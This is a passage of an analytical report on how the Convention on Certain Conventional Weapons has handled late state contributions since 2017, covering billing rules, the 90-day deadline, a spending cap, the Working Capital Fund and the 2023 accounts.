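The United Nations report on the November 2017 annual meeting lists 18 financial measures, several of which deal with billing. The secretariat now submits to each annual meeting an operational budget for the coming year and a preliminary one for the year after, which the UN can use to send invoices early. In November 2017, states adopted a preliminary budget for 2019, so bills for 2019 could go out during 2018 instead of after the 2018 annual meeting. If the final budget is higher, the UN sends a second round of invoices, but if it is lower, the original bill stands. Each invoice must also show what a state owes from earlier years, and the UN applies any credit to that debt first.

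The measures also require the UN to publish its monthly payment reports on the treaty's website, and the chair to draw attention to them. UNODA was already announcing monthly summaries in early 2017, so this mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

If a state cannot pay and is at least two years behind, the measures encourage it to seek a solution with the UN's finance staff in Geneva and to inform the chair. The threshold matches Article 19 of the UN Charter, under which a member owing two full years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The CCW measures don't include that penalty, and losing a vote would mean little in a body that decides by consensus.

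### The 90-day rule and its fallback

States adopted the UN's 90-day rule as one of their own measures only at the November 2017 meeting, six months after missing the rule's 23 May deadline for the August session.

The 90-day rule immediately conflicted with the schedule set at the same meeting. States planned an expert group session for 9 April 2018 on condition that the money was in place by 1 February, only 67 days before the session. Ninety days before it was 9 January, nine days after the last permitted date for sending the invoices.

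If money is short at the 90-day mark, the chair may propose a cheaper meeting to avoid postponement or cancellation. The meeting can be shorter, include informal sessions or use less interpretation. Member states must approve the measure, which is meant for exceptional cases.

Holding the second week of expert group meetings without interpretation could save up to four-fifths as much as cancelling it. At 2024 prices, interpretation and servicing for one week cost US$92,800, while cancelling the second week saves US$117,300.

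The Biological Weapons Convention cut both meeting time and interpretation in December 2018. Its annual meeting lasted three days instead of the agreed four, directly because of the financial situation, according to BWPP (2018). BWPP's *Informal Thursday* (2018) reports that one of those days had no interpretation and was held in a room normally used for side events. Participants had pointed out earlier in the week that this would put some delegates at a disadvantage and went against efforts to promote multilingualism in international bodies. The same objection would carry more weight in the CCW's expert group, where delegates argue over legal wording and any one of them can withhold consensus.

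### A secretariat without staff

The 2017 measures did little for the staff who organised the meetings. In 2018 the expert group met for its full ten days, but the Implementation Support Unit suspended its functions because there was no money for its staff. Salaries are due every month, but contributions arrive unevenly through the year, and the option to shorten a November meeting does not help pay salaries earlier in the year.

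States at the 2017 annual meeting expected some difficulty and asked the next chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, to identify further ways to stabilise the secretariat's support for the treaty. Reaching Critical Will (2018) lists his report among the documents of the November 2018 meeting, where states took note of it and agreed on several clarifications. But they rejected both a contingency fund and a voluntary reserve that year. Fourteen states spoke individually in the debate on finances, including Brazil, Russia and the United States, and the Non-Aligned Movement spoke twice. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers does not show which of them opposed a reserve.

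States asked UNODA to lend the unit temporary staff in 2019 if there was enough money, but left its longer-term staffing undecided. The effect was visible in who served as secretary of the annual meetings. In 2017 the secretary was the unit's head, Bantan Nugroho, assisted by a colleague from the unit. In 2019 the United Nations listed the secretary only as a political affairs officer.

### The spending limit of 2019

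In November 2019 states adopted a second package of measures. It repeated earlier appeals for debtors to pay as soon as possible and for all states to try to pay before the year begins. It also became slightly firmer with states two years behind. They now have to explain to the annual meeting why they have not paid, and are encouraged to discuss a multi-year payment plan.

The most important change capped the UN secretariat's annual spending, which must stay below the average share of contributions collected by year's end over the previous three years. The stated purpose was to stop unfunded commitments from building up.

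Suppose states owe US$1 million a year and the UN collected 88, 90 and 92 percent in the last three years. The average is 90 percent, so spending must stay below US$900,000. If the UN collects 92 percent again, at least US$20,000 is left over. If it collects only 80 percent, spending close to the limit produces a deficit of nearly US$100,000. The three-year average then falls to 87.3 percent, and the next year's limit falls to about US$873,000.

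The limit therefore prevents repeated deficits by reducing activity. States are still billed for the whole million but plan only about nine-tenths of the work. When some states don't pay, all member states get fewer meetings, fewer documents or a smaller staff, and the debtors lose no more than the others. Under the old practice, the UN preserved the programme by holding the meeting and carrying the debt, which hid the problem.

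The calculation still does not account for when contributions arrive during the year. It uses year-end collection rates, so a contribution received in December counts in full even though it came too late to pay for a session in August. A treaty could therefore stay within the spending limit every year and still run out of cash each summer.

Because money was limited, some states wanted the support unit's contracts to have priority over other spending. The 2019 meeting did not settle this and asked the next chair to hold consultations on it in March 2020.

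### A reserve for salaries only

States agreed to the Working Capital Fund, which they had refused a year earlier, to solve the problem of timing. The United Nations report doesn't explain why they changed their minds, but the most likely reason is the suspension of the support unit.

Only CCW member states may contribute to the fund, and they cannot withdraw their money unless it closes. The UN may use the fund only for short-term cash to pay the support unit's staff while it waits for contributions it can reasonably expect. In any year, the UN may not withdraw more than those expected contributions, which it estimates from the same three-year average as the spending limit. It must repay the fund as soon as contributions arrive, and it may never use the fund to cover arrears.

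Under these rules, the fund could not have paid directly for a session like the one lost in August 2017, because it does not cover interpreters and translators. It could have helped indirectly by advancing money for the salaries, which would have left more cash for the session.

The fund's minimum target is one year of the unit's staff costs, so a full fund would keep the staff employed for a year even if no contributions arrived for months, provided the UN could still expect them eventually.

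### How two other treaties handled the same problem

The Mine Ban Convention, which shares its meeting costs on the same UN scale, added a 15 percent contingency to its cost estimates. For a meeting expected to cost US$100,000, states receive bills totaling US$115,000. The meeting can then go ahead even if 13 percent of the billed amount never arrives, because states that pay on time in effect lend the missing share.

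The CCW later did the same on a smaller scale, with a 5 percent contingency that covers a shortfall of just under 5 percent of the bills. A contingency raises the bills of states that pay, while the spending limit reduces the work done for all states.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a voluntary working capital fund in December 2018, a year before CCW members did the same. The fund has not ended long-standing debts. In 2025 the convention's members were still discussing when to offer payment plans to states with several years of arrears, according to CBW Events (2025).

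### What the 2023 accounts show

States debated finances again at the November 2022 annual meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2022) lists Russia, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Cuba, South Korea and Algeria among the speakers. New measures at the end of that year allowed the UN to close the accounts for 2018 to 2022. CCW's *Overview of financial situation* (2023) gives the results as of 31 October 2023.

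| Item | US$ |
|---|---|
| Estimated costs for 2023 | 1,362,200 |
| Unpaid for 2023 | 84,393 |
| Unpaid for earlier years | about 173,000 |
| Overpayments credited to states after the closure of the 2018–2022 accounts | about 2,100,000 |
| Working Capital Fund | 227,221 |
| Target for the fund | 562,800 |

About 6 percent of the year's money was missing. The total debt for all years, about US$257,000, was less than half of the US$564,698 that states had owed in March 2017. Part of the drop is due to timing, because many states have not yet paid their current bills in March, but most have by the end of October. The overview gives no figure for October 2017, which would allow a fairer comparison.

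The support unit was fully staffed in 2023. All meetings went ahead, which the overview attributes to the contingency. But if the 5 percent contingency applied to the whole estimate, it came to only about US$65,000, somewhat less than the amount still unpaid at the end of October.

Payment was also late. The annual meeting opened on 15 November, so its full budget should have been in the account 90 days earlier, by 17 August, but it was not complete until October. The meeting took place anyway, which suggests that the UN no longer treated the 90-day deadline as absolute. According to the overview, however, if states paid as slowly in 2024, one or more meetings at the end of the year might have to be smaller.

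From 2018 to 2022, states that paid their bills built up credits of about US$2.1 million, the amount they had contributed beyond their final share of the costs. This is more than the entire estimate for 2023 and about eight times what other states owed. The overview does not break down the amount, but lower spending under the 2019 limit probably contributed, as did meetings not held because of the pandemic and vacancies in the support unit. The treaty's trouble in those years came more from money that was late or tied up in open accounts than from an overall shortage.

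The 2017 measures should have returned surplus money to states sooner. They required the UN to close each year's account within 12 months and apply any credit to the bills for the year after that, so a surplus from 2018 would have reduced a state's bill for 2020. States instead received the credits on their invoices for 2023 and 2024.

The UN suggested that states donate some of their credits to the Working Capital Fund, which stood at 40 percent of its target. The shortfall was about US$336,000, or 16 percent of the credits. In the year to October 2023, the fund received one contribution, US$32,000 from Spain. Its balance would have paid for the support unit for just under five months.

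### Meetings and money in 2025 and 2026

The annual meeting was shortened from three days to one in 2025, but this was because it lacked a chair. According to the United Nations, three regional groups told the support unit in September that they had no candidate. In October the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and take only the administrative decisions needed for 2026.

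In its *Working paper* (2025), Brazil regretted that the annual meeting had passed without substantive discussion for the third year in a row, and blamed "procedural impasses". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) describes similar difficulty in finding a chair for the 2026 review conference and calls this unsurprising because some states had refused to confirm the rules of procedure at past meetings. The Non-Aligned Movement had the right to nominate that chair too, but could not find a candidate. A Swiss ambassador took the post in June 2026, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

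The 2025 meeting still approved the following year's programme "subject to available resources" and recalled an earlier appeal to states to honour their financial obligations. Its final report gives no figure for arrears, so it is unclear whether payment has improved since 2023. The 2026 programme included ten days for the expert group and a five-day review conference. CCW's *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) put the cost of the conference at US$299,100. The expert group adopted its report on 4 September, its last scheduled day, and the review conference ran for its full week in November.

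The conference made two decisions that raise costs. It created a full-time post in the support unit to handle a growing workload, and it gave the expert group ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted final document. The estimated cost of ten days is now US$348,700, about 7 percent more than for 2024. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that the conference approved the 2027 costs.

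Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for 25 days in 2027 to negotiate a new protocol, while the United States had proposed ten. At 2024 prices, 25 days would have cost about US$677,000, roughly twice as much as ten. 日本時事新聞 describes the dispute as being over whether the result should be legally binding and does not mention cost.

The new post also makes the Working Capital Fund harder to fill, because the fund's target rises with the unit's staff costs. Even without the new post, those costs were due to reach US$620,900 in 2026. The fund's 2023 balance would cover 37 percent of that amount.

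The expert group's next session opens on 1 March 2027, so under the 90-day rule its funding was due by 1 December 2026. That was eleven days after the review conference ended and 30 days before the last permitted date for sending the invoices. States could not meet that deadline by paying an ordinary invoice on time. The UN would need to have invoiced them early, based on a preliminary budget, or to hold enough credits from previous years.
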